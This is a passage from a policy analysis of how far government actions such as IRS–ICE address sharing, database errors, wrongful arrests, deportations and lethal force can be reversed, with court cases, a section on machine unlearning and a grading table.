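An examiner can confirm that a particular computer no longer holds a file, and access logs, where an agency keeps them, can show whether anyone copied it, but nobody can prove that no other copy exists. In the Massachusetts case, a DHS official declared that the data were on the government computer of one "lead architect" and that only this person had access. The same official said that ICE had made the data available to another team on the day they arrived. Talwani noted that the declaration did not name the architect or say whether that person was an employee or a contractor.

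ICE's security record gives little reason to trust such assurances. An IRS review in November 2023 found problems with how ICE protected tax information, and some were still unresolved when ICE received the data. ICE sent its plan for fixing them in July 2025, without completion dates. It also said it had told staff to view tax information at prosecutors' offices instead of receiving it directly, but TIGTA could not verify this practice.

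Deleting the IRS file would also leave ICE with what it learned from using it. ICE compared the addresses with its own list and found about 33,000 new ones. The other 14,000 or so presumably matched addresses it already had, confirming that those were current. If ICE deleted the file but kept a list of the confirmed addresses, it would keep much of the file's value.

### Banning use

On February 5, 2026, Talwani barred DHS and ICE from viewing, copying, distributing, relying on or otherwise acting on the tax information. She did not order them to delete it. ICE had to give a copy of her order to the person whose computer held the file and confirm by February 10 that it had done so. This makes the ban easier to enforce because it is clear who would be in contempt for violating it.

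A judge can check whether someone opened the file if the computer keeps a log. Checking where an officer got an address is much harder, because ICE has its own databases and an officer who finds a man at home can often point to another source. ICE proposed to tag the addresses as restricted IRS data before loading them into its systems. The tags would help unless someone copied an address by hand.

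Talwani also doubted that ICE could confine the addresses to criminal cases. Its officers decide during the same initial inquiry whether to recommend prosecution or pursue ordinary deportation, and by then they would already have used the address.

If ICE's account is right, her order came in time to avoid a harder cleanup. The official declared that ICE had not yet loaded the addresses into any of the three record systems named in its agreement with the IRS. If it had, someone would have had to trace up to 33,000 changed entries through those systems and everything connected to them.

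The ban is temporary, and the government has asked the federal appeals court in Boston to end it (Shaw, 2026, *Gov urges 1st Circuit to lift block on IRS-ICE data sharing*). At the hearing on October 7, the judges suggested that the government's reading of the exception could expose nearly anyone's tax returns, according to Law360's *1st Circ. Skeptical Of Legal Basis For IRS-ICE Data Sharing*.

### Evidence, corrections and notices

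Courts can also exclude evidence that officials obtained unlawfully, and any further evidence it led them to. Prosecutors can often avoid this by showing that they had another source or would have found the evidence anyway. In *INS v. Lopez-Mendoza* (1984), the Supreme Court held that the exclusion rule generally does not apply in deportation hearings, though it left open an exception for egregious violations. Federal appeals courts have generally declined to exclude evidence just because officials got it in breach of section 6103, reasoning that Congress provided other penalties.

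A more basic difficulty is that a bar on evidence has no effect on what officials already know. Officers can use an address to find and arrest someone, and the government rarely needs to produce that address in court afterward.

The Privacy Act of 1974 generally requires an agency to keep an account of the records it discloses and to send corrections to the recipients. The agency can show that it sent a correction, but it cannot easily check whether each recipient changed its file or warned anyone it had passed the record to. The act also protects only US citizens and permanent residents, so it would not cover many of the people on ICE's list.

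Corrections would still matter for anyone the program confused with someone else. Talwani cited evidence that nearly half of Korean Americans share one of three surnames and that many immigrant families share homes or post office boxes. Even an exact match on name and address could confuse a father and son who share both. ICE might then look for the wrong man, who might be a citizen.

**Notice to the people affected** lets them find a lawyer, report a mistake or sue, but it does not take any information back. A taxpayer can claim at least $1,000 for each unlawful disclosure, unless the official made a good-faith mistake about the law. For 42,695 disclosures, the minimum would total about $42.7 million. The right to sue expires two years after the taxpayer discovers the disclosure, and it is of little use to someone who never does.

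The law requires the IRS to notify a taxpayer only in limited circumstances, such as when prosecutors charge someone over the disclosure. Shaw reports in *IRS-ICE Data Sharing Error Admission Sparks Congressional, Legal Backlash* that in February 2026 eight senators asked the IRS and DHS whether they had told the people affected and whether officers had arrested, detained or deported any of them. Practical difficulty would be a poor excuse for not writing to these people, because the IRS had just looked up the last known address of every one.

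### Why two rulings from one appeals court agree

On February 24, 2026, less than three weeks after Talwani's order, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled for the government in a separate case. Immigrant groups had challenged the agreement between the IRS and ICE in March 2025, before the IRS shared any addresses. They warned in their amended complaint that once the data was shared, it would be "virtually impossible to undo the harm" by limiting how ICE used it, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Reported DHS asks IRS for information about undocumented immigrants*. They lost in the trial court that May, and the IRS sent the addresses in August.

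The appeals court upheld the refusal to block the agreement. Edwards (2026), writing for the panel in *Centro de Trabajadores Unidos v. Bessent*, held that section 6103 lets the IRS disclose an address by itself, provided it has received a valid request. The plaintiffs had argued that the exception covers an address only when it accompanies other information. Edwards found the statute's text clear enough to settle the point and noted that the IRS's earlier policy could not override it.

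Talwani had favored the narrower reading. She relied partly on a 1982 White House memo, which explained that Congress had amended the exception because the IRS could not send other information about a taxpayer without saying whom it concerned. The two courts disagree on this point. But Talwani also found that ICE's request broke the law even under the government's reading, because it named one official for more than a million cases and gave no specific reason for any. Edwards did not address that question, writing that the court was not ruling on anything the agencies had done after finalizing the agreement.

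On September 8, 2026, the D.C. Circuit unanimously upheld Kollar-Kotelly's order in the Center for Taxpayer Rights case. The court considered the program in practice, which departed from the written agreement it had considered in *Centro*. The agreement required ICE to supply each taxpayer's address, but the program accepted any five or nine digits, according to the judges, quoted in Law & Crime's *Appeals court slams Trump's 'weak sauce' argument for sharing tax returns* (2026). The program also failed to limit the information to officials working on each case. When the government relied on *Centro* at the hearing, Judge Patricia Millett, who sat on both panels, answered that the IRS's own declaration was the "rubber meets the road document", according to Bloomberg Government's *IRS-DHS Data Sharing Execution Questioned by Appeals Court*.

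The IRS may give ICE an address in response to a proper request, but it may not give ICE 47,000 addresses through this program. The fault is partly procedural, so ICE could lawfully obtain some of the same addresses again. For each taxpayer, ICE would have to supply an address, identify the officers on the case and explain why they need the information, which few agencies could do for a million people in one letter.

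The appeals court also kept a requirement that the IRS give notice before it discloses more taxpayer data. An earlier order in the case required 24 hours' notice to the court and the plaintiffs so that either could act in time, according to Democracy Forward's *Decision Follows Preliminary Ruling in September, Marks Major Victory for Taxpayers’ Privacy*. The judges thought advance notice was a reasonable balance because unlawful disclosures "would likely be difficult or impossible to remedy", as quoted in FedScoop's *Appeals court keeps block on IRS from sharing taxpayer data with ICE* (2026). The government had objected that notice would expose its investigations, but the trial court lets it file under seal.

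This is a delay requirement in the strict sense, and the judges based it on how hard the action is to undo. The facts support their reasoning. The strongest remedy after the August transfer was a ban on using the data, and it worked as well as it did largely because ICE had not yet loaded the data.

### Social Security records and DOGE

A court can freeze a disclosure only if it knows about it. In February 2025 ICE asked the Social Security Administration for immigrants' addresses, and the acting commissioner supplied tens of thousands, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Community Economic Development Center of Southeastern Massachusetts v. Scott Bessent*. In January 2026 Judge Talwani nevertheless declined to issue an order against the Social Security Administration because the evidence was insufficient to find that it had shared tax information with ICE or was likely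 to.

The agency had also opened its systems to DOGE. In March 2025 Judge Ellen Hollander of Maryland ordered DOGE staff to delete any non-anonymized personal data they had taken from those systems. In June the Supreme Court suspended her later order against DOGE and let its staff use the records while the case continued.

Seven months later, in January 2026, the Justice Department corrected its earlier statements to the Maryland court, saying that DOGE staff had shared data in March 2025 through servers of Cloudflare, an outside company that the agency had not approved for this purpose. The agency could not determine what they had shared or whether it was still on the servers. A deletion order would have been of limited use even if it had remained in force, because the agency could not give a judge a full list of what to delete.

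In August 2025 Charles Borges, then the agency's chief data officer, alleged in a whistleblower complaint that DOGE staff had copied a database covering more than 300 million people to a cloud system without proper independent oversight. He warned that if criminals got into the copy, the government might have to issue everyone a new Social Security number. The agency replied that the data were secure and that it knew of no breach. In March 2026 *The Washington Post* reported that the agency's inspector general was investigating a claim that a former DOGE engineer had kept copies of Social Security databases. The engineer denied the claim.

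The government could in principle replace every number, at enormous expense, but it cannot issue new birth dates or parents' names, which the same database also holds.

### Living people recorded as dead

In April 2025 the administration added more than 6,000 living immigrants to the Social Security file of dead people, *The New York Times* and other newspapers reported. Banks, employers and government agencies use death records to block fraud, so a person listed as dead can lose access to an account, a job or benefits. Officials hoped the loss would push these immigrants to leave the country.

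Correcting one such entry is routine. The agency has said that fewer than a third of one percent of the death reports it receives are wrong, which could still mean up to 10,000 mistakes among roughly three million deaths a year. A person wrongly listed as dead can take identification to a Social Security office, and the agency will correct its record and provide a letter to show to banks and others. Organizations that receive the death data also receive updates, but the agency cannot see whether each of them has applied a correction, so the person may have to show the letter to one company after another.

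The April entries were harder to correct because the agency had made them deliberately, and the ordinary procedure assumes that both sides want the file to be accurate. A false entry takes seconds to change, but the only person with a reason to request the change is the immigrant, who may be too afraid of arrest to take her papers to a government office. Even if she succeeds, the correction does not undo lost wages or a missed rent payment.

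### Fingerprints

In 2015 the Office of Personnel Management discovered that hackers had stolen records from background investigations covering 21.5 million people. It first estimated that the records included the fingerprints of 1.1 million people, then raised the figure to 5.6 million. This was a theft, not an official act, but it left the agency in the same position as a wrongful disclosure would have.

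Unlike a stolen card number, which a bank can cancel and replace within days, stolen fingerprints cannot be replaced. The agency said at the time that thieves had limited ways to misuse the prints, but acknowledged that this could change as technology developed. A person who was 25 in 2015 may therefore face risks in 2055 that nobody could describe when the theft happened.

The government offered compensation and protection instead. Congress extended free identity monitoring for the victims through September 2026, and in 2022 a court approved a $63 million settlement for people who had lost money. Credit monitoring can detect a loan taken out in a victim's name, but it would not detect the use of a copied fingerprint to open a door or to identify an intelligence officer traveling under another name.

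Agencies can reduce the damage by requiring more than a fingerprint to prove identity. They can also store a distorted version of each print and change the distortion after a theft, much as a bank changes a card number. This works only if the agency has not kept the original prints, and it does not help the 5.6 million people whose prints were already stolen.

### Models trained on records

If an agency trains a model on records it should not have had, deleting the records does not remove their influence on the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. The agency could delete the model too, as the Federal Trade Commission has required some companies to do. In 2021, for example, it made the photo app Everalbum delete facial recognition models built from users' pictures. Deleting a model removes the records' influence from the copies that the regulator knows about, but it also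 destroys whatever the model learned from lawful data.

*Machine unlearning* aims to remove the influence of particular records while keeping the rest of the model. The most dependable way is to retrain without them. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2021) describes a method that needs less computation, which divides the data into separate parts, trains one model on each and combines their answers. If an agency uses 20 equal parts and must remove one person, it retrains only one model, with about a twentieth of the computation. But if the 47,000 taxpayers were scattered at random, every part would contain some of them, and the agency would have to retrain all 20 models. It could avoid this only if it had put the data from each outside source in a separate part from the start.

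Methods that need less computation adjust the finished model until it stops producing the unwanted information, but they can hide information without removing it. Zhang, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, tested language models after unlearning, then again after storing their parameters with less precision, a common way to reduce the computing resources needed to run models. With methods designed to preserve general ability, the models retained on average 21% of the supposedly forgotten knowledge at full precision and 83% after this compression. Testing only the full-precision version would have greatly underestimated how much knowledge remained.

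Verifying that a model has unlearned data is harder when its owner does not want to comply. Zhang, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Verification of Machine Unlearning is Fragile*, designed procedures that let a dishonest owner pass the existing kinds of check while keeping information from the data. Thudi, Jia, Shumailov and colleagues (2022), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, showed why examining the final model cannot settle whether the owner has unlearned the data. Training adjusts the parameters in many small steps, each based on a handful of records, and an owner can often find other records that would have produced almost the same adjustment at a given step. By substituting them throughout, the owner can write a plausible training history for the same model that never includes the disputed records.

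A judge who wants proof would therefore need an auditor to watch the retraining, with access to the data and the code. That is much more work than wiping one architect's computer, and the auditor would still have to rely on someone's assurance that no copy of the old model remained.

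## Detention, deportation and the use of force

A wrongful arrest is harder to undo than a wrong database entry, and a deportation is usually harder still because another government may have to cooperate. Deaths caused by the use of force cannot be undone.

### Student records terminated in bulk

US schools report on their foreign students through SEVIS, a database that ICE runs. When ICE marks a student's record as terminated, the school may stop her from studying or working.

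In spring 2025 ICE ran the names of just under 1.3 million students through the National Crime Information Center, a police database. Andre Watson, a senior Homeland Security official, described the process to Judge Ana Reyes at a hearing in *Patel v. Lyons* (2025), in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia. An automated batch search returned more than 16,000 hits. A hit does not mean that someone committed a crime, because the database also lists missing people and people who were arrested but never charged. Ten to twenty employees, with help from contractors, worked on this for two to three weeks, checking whether the hits belonged to the right people. ICE then sent just over 6,400 names to the State Department in daily spreadsheets.

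The State Department revoked more than 3,000 valid visas. The other students had expired visas, but their stay was still lawful because a visa only allows travel to the country. On April 1 Watson sent the State Department a list of 735 names. The department replied within a day, asking ICE to terminate the records of the students without valid visas. Fifteen minutes later an official in Watson's division told colleagues to terminate the records of everyone on the list.

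Akshar Patel was on that list because police had once stopped him for speeding and cited him for reckless driving. The case was dismissed, and he had told the government about it at least twice. Watson said his staff had examined each person's criminal history, but the American Institute of Physics' *Details on the ‘Student Criminal Alien Initiative’* (2026) says it remains unclear whether such a review spared anyone.

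ICE later checked for people it had confused with others of the same name and found 23 false matches, about one for every 280 names it had referred. Nearly all the harm therefore came from the rule that treated a traffic citation as a reason to terminate a record, so ICE could reverse the terminations together. On April 25 a government lawyer announced that ICE would restore the records, at least temporarily. By then students had filed nearly a hundred federal lawsuits (Michigan Public, 2025). According to Campus Safety's *Trump Administration Restores Thousands of International Student Visas* (2025), the government had told congressional committees on April 10 that it had terminated more than 4,700 records. The final number may be higher, given how many names ICE referred.

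The State Department declined to restore the visas it had revoked, according to the American Institute of Physics' *Developments following SEVIS record reactivations*. A student with an active SEVIS record but no valid visa can finish her degree, but if she goes home she needs a new visa to return. Some students had already left the country, and Arab News' *The US government has a new policy* reports that others went into hiding.

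The government's lawyer, Johnny Walker, told Reyes that a terminated record was only a "red flag" for schools and agencies to investigate, and that Patel had been lawfully in the country throughout. But Patel's record gave the reason for termination as "failure to maintain status", and the SEVIS website indicated that students terminated for violating their status had no grace period before they must leave. Walker conceded that this was not necessarily the right reason, and guessed that someone had picked it from a menu because it was the only option with a box for typing in details. Students who left because of that entry gave up their studies even though, by the government's own account, it had not made their presence unlawful. Reyes pointed out that ICE could first have written to the universities to ask them to look into the hits.

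### Arrests after face-recognition matches

Face-recognition software compares a picture, such as a still from a shop's camera, with stored photographs and lists the most similar faces. Police then decide whom to investigate. Even a very accurate program produces false matches when it searches a large collection. If it wrongly matches one stranger in a million, a search of 50 million license photographs will return about 50 wrong people, whether or not the collection includes the person in the picture.

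In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams outside his home on suspicion of stealing watches and held him for about 30 hours. Facial recognition software had matched a blurry image from the shop to his old driver's license photograph. A security contractor, who had seen the theft only on video, then picked him out of a set of photographs. This second check added little because the contractor was judging the same resemblance that had led the software to choose Williams.

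Detroit paid Williams $300,000 in a 2024 settlement and agreed that its police would not arrest anyone based solely on a face-recognition result or a photo lineup that follows directly from one. The agreement requires a delay, since officers must find independent evidence before making an arrest.

Longer detention usually causes more losses that release cannot repair. Detroit police held Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for about 11 hours in 2023 over a carjacking, and she went to a hospital for dehydration afterward. Nijeer Parks spent ten days in a New Jersey jail in 2019. Angela Lipps, a Tennessee grandmother, spent more than five months in jail from July 2025 after police in Fargo, North Dakota, linked her to a bank fraud through a face-recognition match. Bank records showed that she had been in Tennessee. North Dakota journalists reported that she had lost her home, her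 car and her dog by the time she got out. A court can clear her record and the police can compensate her, but she would have to find a new home herself.

These cases came to light because the people arrested had alibis and lawyers. In a January 2025 investigation, the *Washington Post* counted at least eight such wrongful arrests in the United States. The true number is probably higher because police often do not tell defendants that they used the software.

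ICE officers carry a similar tool, Mobile Fortify, on their phones. In January 2026 the news site 404 Media reported that the app had returned two different names for a detained woman in Oregon. An officer who acts on a wrong name may attach another person's deportation order to the detainee.

### Court-ordered releases from immigration detention

A detainee who believes ICE is holding her unlawfully can file a petition for *habeas corpus*, which asks a judge to make the government justify the detention or release her. By February 2026, detainees had filed more than 20,200 petitions since President Trump took office, and more than 400 judges had ruled against the government in at least 4,421 cases since October, according to a Reuters count reported in Truthout's *Judges Have Ruled That Over 4400 ICE Detentions Since October Were Illegal*. ICE was then holding about 68,000 people, 75% more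 than when Trump took office. A later Politico count, quoted in NewsOne's *Judges Have Repeatedly Ruled Against Trump Immigration Policies*, found more than 10,000 rulings against the detentions, about 90% of all cases. The number was 16,000 in an August headline (World Socialist Web Site's *Trump’s lawless deportation machine* (2026)), though the outlet strongly opposes the administration.

Few of these rulings seem to involve mistaken identity. Most concern a policy of detaining people without a chance to argue for release. Officials adopted the policy, and none of the counts shows how many detainees were found with the help of software. The pattern still resembles a batch action, because one legal position produced thousands of similar detentions. Judges have corrected them mostly one petition at a time, so a detainee without a lawyer may stay locked up under a policy that another judge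 in the same courthouse has rejected many times.

People released from ICE detention also do not always get back everything ICE took. Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Aggressive ICE Tactics Often Checked by Federal Courts* reports that Minnesota's chief federal judge found more than 100 violations of court orders in immigration cases. Another judge there ordered the state's top federal prosecutor and ICE officials to explain why the agency had not returned people's property when it released them. Without their papers, released people may be unable to work or prove that they are allowed to stay. Wrongly dismissed federal employees can recover wages under the Back Pay Act, but no equivalent law covers wrongly detained immigrants, who must sue for damages.

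Release from detention may also be temporary. JURIST's *Trump administration has transferred 17,400 people to more than 30 countries* reports that two advocacy groups, Human Rights First and Refugees International, found that the government re-arrested some people who had won release and sent them to countries other than their own.

### What the government told the Supreme Court about returns

The Supreme Court relied partly on the government's brief when it concluded in *Nken v. Holder* that deportation alone is not irreparable. The government claimed in the brief, without citing a source, that "by policy and practice" it helped people who won their cases return.

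The U.S. Department of Justice (2012) told the Court in a letter that the statement rested on emails between agencies. No statute covered the issue, and the government had no established procedure. Officials handled the few cases individually, usually by asking an embassy to issue a travel document. If a person did not need to attend further hearings, the government would probably leave her abroad until she won the right to live in the United States. Those who did return paid their own fares, and ICE could detain them again on arrival.

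The emails became public because immigrant advocates sued for them, and in February 2012 a New York judge ordered the government to disclose them. The advocates had also collected accounts from people who had won in court after removal and then struggled to return. Embassies and field offices were unsure what to do, and deported people could find little information about how to apply. The department wrote that it was "not confident" that the process had worked as consistently as its brief implied. It still thought the Court was right that return can be effective relief, and pointed to a new directive as the remedy.

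Under that directive, ICE will normally facilitate a person's return if an appeals court restores her permanent residence or if her presence is necessary for her immigration case. ICE defines facilitating a return as allowing the person to travel, for example with a letter that lets her board a commercial flight, and, if warranted, admitting her temporarily when she lands. The directive does not commit ICE to paying for the ticket.

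The letter did not ask the Court to act, and *Nken* remains the law. In 2025 a federal appeals court refused to pause the removal of a man named Sarkisov, repeating that removal "is not categorically irreparable", according to FindLaw. His two-page motion had said only that he would suffer irreparable harm. Someone who fears torture can still win a pause under *Nken*, but must prove that fear before removal, often while detained and without a lawyer. Nken himself never had to use the return process, because the government agreed not to remove him while his case continued.

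### Who came back in 2025 and 2026

The table lists six people whom courts ordered the government to help bring back. The dates and outcomes come mainly from the Immigration Policy Tracking Project, Michigan Public's *His mistaken deportation was thought to be unique* (2026) and Axios' *5 of the most-botched deportations of Trump 2.0*.

| Person | Removal | Order to return | Last reported position |
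|---|---|---|---|
| Kilmar Abrego Garcia | El Salvador, March 2025 | April 2025 | Back in June 2025, about 12 weeks after removal |
| O.C.G. | Mexico, February 2025, then Guatemala | May 2025 | Back in June 2025, about 15 weeks after removal |
| Daniel Lozano-Camargo ("Cristian") | El Salvador, March 2025, then Venezuela | April 2025 | Whereabouts unknown in March 2026 |
| Jordin Melgar-Salmeron | El Salvador, May 2025 | June 2025 | In a Salvadoran prison in early 2026 |
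| Any Lucia Lopez Belloza | Honduras, November 2025 | February 2026 | Declined the government's flight |
| Federico Reyes Vasquez | Mexico, December 2025 | Deadline of February 5, 2026 | In Mexico shortly before the deadline |

Two of the six are known to have returned, O.C.G. within two weeks of the order and Abrego Garcia after about nine weeks. The government can also reverse a deportation quickly when it chooses to. ICE deported Evenezer Cortez Martinez to Mexico in March 2025, although a program for people who arrived as children protected him. The agency let him return after two weeks.

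These people differ from Nken, who asked to stay while a court reviewed a removal that the law otherwise allowed. The government removed most of them in violation of a court order or a protection they already held. Their cases are a fair test of whether returns work in practice, but not of how often ordinary applicants would succeed.

Even successful returns did not fully undo the deportations. When Abrego Garcia landed, the government charged him with human smuggling, which he denies, and he spent months in detention before a judge ordered his release in December 2025. The government then sought to send him to an African country, although Costa Rica had agreed to take him. O.C.G. had gone into hiding in Guatemala, the country he had fled, after Mexico sent him there. After his return to the United States, he was released on bond while his case continued.

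Software is not known to have chosen any of the six for removal. Most of the reported mistakes came from incomplete lists and messages. The ICE official Robert Cerna told the court that Abrego Garcia had been an alternate on the flight list and moved up as others dropped off. The list did not show that an immigration judge had barred his removal to El Salvador. ICE removed Melgar-Salmeron about thirty minutes after a court paused his removal, in what court records call a "confluence of errors". ICE knew of the order protecting Reyes Vasquez, but the division that deported him did not.

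In March 2025 the government also flew 137 Venezuelans to CECOT, a prison in El Salvador, under the Alien Enemies Act, an 18th-century wartime law, and accused them of belonging to the gang Tren de Aragua. According to a form that their lawyers filed in court, officers gave each person points for things such as tattoos and treated eight points as proof of membership. People filled in the form, but a crude score can repeat the same error across a group whether a person or a program calculates it.

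### The removals that a query found

In its 2024 settlement of a lawsuit known as J.O.P., the government promised not to remove certain asylum seekers who had arrived as unaccompanied children until officials decided their applications. In early March 2026 the court and the asylum seekers' lawyers thought ICE had wrongly removed at most a dozen of these asylum seekers. Kimberly Sicard, an asylum officer, then testified that the number was in the "low 100s", according to Talking Points Memo's *Trump Admin Wrongfully Deported More Than 100 Asylum Seekers* (2026). She said the cases had come to light in the previous three to four weeks, after officials "queried systems". Judge Stephanie Gallagher had ordered the government to produce witnesses at around the same time.

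By June 26 the government had confirmed 54 such removals and identified 53 more possible ones. In November Gallagher found at least 84, according to Law360's *Md. Judge Extends Asylum Deal Over 84 Wrongful Removals*.

The government could evidently find most of these people by searching its own records. Running the same search before each flight would have caused a short delay and kept many of them in the country. On July 29, Gallagher ordered ICE to run this search before removing anyone. But she also found that ICE had removed some people after learning that the settlement might protect them, which a better search would not prevent, and she held DHS and ICE in civil contempt.

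ICE deported one of the asylum seekers, a 19-year-old known as E.L.A., to El Salvador in March 2026 (Talking Points Memo, *Teen Deported TWICE in Violation of Multiple Court Orders*, 2026). On August 7 he boarded a plane back to the United States and surrendered to immigration officers. They detained him for weeks, and ICE then deported him to El Salvador again (ABC News, *Judge finds Trump administration in contempt for twice deporting asylum-seeker*, 2026). On September 25 Gallagher found the government in contempt and ordered it to bring him back a second time.

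### What blocked the other returns

A US court cannot order a Salvadoran prison to release a prisoner, because another government controls it. In April 2025 the Supreme Court upheld an order that the US government "facilitate" Abrego Garcia's release, but told judges to respect the president's role in foreign affairs. That July the government told a court that it could not find Melgar-Salmeron. A prisoner exchange that summer sent the 137 Venezuelans from CECOT to Venezuela. The D.C. Circuit (2025) then canceled an order meant to help them challenge their detention, because circumstances had changed.

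Judge James Boasberg tried again in February 2026, in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *J.G.G. v. Trump* (2026). He had found that the government denied the men due process, and he ordered it to offer travel letters and pay airfares for those in third countries, and to admit into custody any who reached a US border post. He reasoned that otherwise the government could deport people without a hearing and then refuse them one because they were abroad. He left out men still in Venezuela because of the government's foreign policy concerns. Their lawyers could say only that at least a handful wanted to continue their cases.

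The appeals court heard the government's challenge on September 25. Associated Press' *Appeals court appears divided in case over Venezuelan migrants deported* (2026) reports that Judge Neomi Rao saw no evidence that the United States could have produced the men on demand. Judge Harry Edwards saw plenty of evidence of continuing US control. Judge Raymond Randolph suggested that the men had already received what habeas corpus offers, since El Salvador had released them. Their lawyer, Lee Gelernt, answered that release in a country they had fled was not a remedy. The article does not report that any of the 137 has come back, and their lawyers have been in contact with only about two-thirds of them.

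Bringing a deported person back into detention restores her court case but not the life she had before, and fear of detention can keep people from returning. Lopez Belloza, a college student, was flying home for Thanksgiving when officers detained her. A judge ordered ICE not to deport her or move her out of the state. ICE sent her to Texas before officials had seen the order, then deported her about 48 hours after her arrest. A government lawyer apologized in court. When the government later offered her a return flight, she declined because she feared that ICE would detain and deport her again. Judge Richard Stearns dismissed her case, writing that by declining she had given up his last basis for jurisdiction. Her fear was reasonable, because a 2015 deportation order that she had not known about was still in force. Cristian's lawyers said that he was apprehensive for similar reasons, before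 they lost contact with him.

Gallagher shared the frustration of Cristian's lawyers at an apparent lack of good faith, but she declined to pursue criminal contempt, partly because they had not sued the State Department, which could have arranged his return directly.

Judge Dana Sabraw of San Diego ordered ICE on February 5, 2026, to bring back three mothers and their children, some of them US citizens. A 2023 settlement over family separation protected the families. ICE had told them to bring their passports to routine appointments, then took them into custody and removed them. Sabraw ordered the government to pay their fares because it had deceived them. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project does not record whether they returned.

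Deportation to a third country adds another government that may have to agree to a return. The United States has sent more than 17,400 people to over 30 countries under such arrangements, and on September 29 the Supreme Court let these deportations continue for now (News From The States, *US Supreme Court allows Trump to resume deportations outside immigrants' home countries*, 2026). In late October a judge told officials to appear in his Tucson courtroom unless they could prove that a Phoenix man was on his way back from Equatorial Guinea (Bregel, *Judge to U.S. officials*, 2026). In November another judge ordered the return of a Nicaraguan from the Central African Republic (ABC News, *Judge orders return of Nicaraguan immigrant deported to country in Africa*, 2026). On December 3 a Colorado judge ordered the return of a Guinean mother of three whom ICE had sent to Ghana, where she had never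 lived (Rahman, *Judge orders ICE to return deported woman, calls conduct 'disgraceful'*, 2026).

### The government's case, and how many errors there are

DHS says it complies with all court orders, that judges have erred, and that it should deport anyone in the country illegally. It denied any mistake in Reyes Vasquez's case, saying ICE received the order only after he had gone. A spokeswoman said the government had removed the Venezuelans "under the proper legal authorities" (Martínez-Beltrán, 2026, *Federal judge orders return of Venezuelan migrants deported to El Salvador*). The Justice Department argues that courts should not second-guess sensitive foreign affairs. It told Boasberg that his proposals could damage US interests, but eventually said it would rather return the men, at their own expense, than hold hearings by video.

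The government is right that some of these people had valid deportation orders, so returning them would give them a hearing but not necessarily a right to stay. This is true of Lopez Belloza. The argument is weaker for Abrego Garcia, who was protected from deportation to the country that received him, and for the J.O.P. group, whom the government had promised not to remove yet.

Known errors are rare compared with the number of deportations. Politico had counted more than 170 improper deportations by mid-September 2026, most of them from one operation in 2025. Adding the 84 people in the J.O.P. case would bring the total to well over 200, even if some appear in both counts. DHS said it had deported 675,000 people by late January, so 250 errors would be fewer than four in 10,000. But that rate covers only the errors someone found. Few deported people have lawyers to argue for their return,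 and the J.O.P. count grew from a dozen to more than a hundred once officials searched for cases.

### Death

A court can still help someone who was wrongly deported and is hiding in Guatemala, but not someone who has died there. Human Rights Watch identified 138 Salvadorans who were killed between 2013 and 2019 after the United States deported them. The group relied largely on press reports and court files, so it probably missed others. It did not show that all these deportations were unlawful, and some victims might have died at home under any policy. Gallagher wrote that Cristian might have disappeared because he chose not to return, but she thought it equally possible that he had suffered the violence that led him to seek asylum.

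Detention can also end in death, which a later release order cannot undo. Reuters counted at least 30 deaths in ICE custody in 2025, the most since 2004.

Lethal force leaves the least time for correction. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on February 28, 2026, and a strike on a school in the southern city of Minab killed about 120 children. US forces were using Maven, a targeting system from the software company Palantir, which helped them strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds. However, many people work on targets at once, and some targets may have been prepared long before the war.

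The software's part in the Minab strike is disputed. Newsweek reported in November 2026 that press accounts citing US officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not published its findings by then. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played. He also said that a human makes the final decision.

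If the cause was an outdated entry, the military can correct it in minutes, and the correction may protect other schools, but the children's deaths cannot be undone. Compensation is also uncertain, because the main US law for suing the government over injuries and deaths excludes claims that arise from combat or in a foreign country. The military may pay the families, but the law does not require it to.

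## Ranking actions by how far they can be undone

An agency can withdraw a layoff notice in a day but may be unable to give a dismissed worker her job back a year later. The table therefore grades specific actions at specific times. Its columns show the results of the five tests: whether what the government took can be returned, whether it has been kept from others, whether it has remained intact over time, whether someone with the power to restore it will do so, and whether one correction can repair a whole batch. "Yes" always makes restoration easier. A dash means the test no longer matters because nothing is left to return.

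| Action | Can be returned | Not in other hands | Intact despite time | Someone can and will restore it | One fix for a batch | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs: layoff notice withdrawn the next day | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Reversible |
| Records: wrong entry corrected before anyone used it | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Reversible |
| Force: removal order canceled before the flight | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Reversible |
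| Money: overpayment to a state, found after a year | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Reversible |
| Money: cash benefit stopped for two years | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Reversible at a cost |
| Jobs: dismissal that has lasted a year | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Reversible at a cost |
| Records: address sent to another agency, not yet used | Partly | No | Yes | Partly | Yes | Reversible at a cost |
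| Force: removal abroad | Partly | No | Partly | Partly | No | Reversible at a cost |
| Money: state-paid home care cut for a year | No | – | – | – | – | Irreversible |
| Jobs: season of field research missed after a dismissal | No | – | – | – | – | Irreversible |
| Records: fingerprint leaked | No | – | – | – | – | Irreversible |
| Force: night in a cell | No | – | – | – | – | Irreversible |
| Force: killing | No | – | – | – | – | Irreversible |

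Each grade covers only what the action took directly. Almost every mistake has some permanent effect, so grading the consequences as well would put nearly every action in the least reversible grade. If an agency stops a benefit for two years, the grade reflects that it can still pay the arrears. If the family lost its home in the meantime, that loss is irreversible, but the grade does not include it.

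The grades for the shared address and the removal abroad are the most debatable. Nobody can make an address secret again once another agency has it, but a ban on using it, like Judge Talwani's, preserves much of the protection that secrecy gave. Whether a removal can be undone depends heavily on the other government. ICE let Evenezer Cortez Martinez return from Mexico after two weeks. Jordin Melgar-Salmeron was still in a Salvadoran prison months after a court ordered his return, and his removal is irreversible if El Salvador never releases him.

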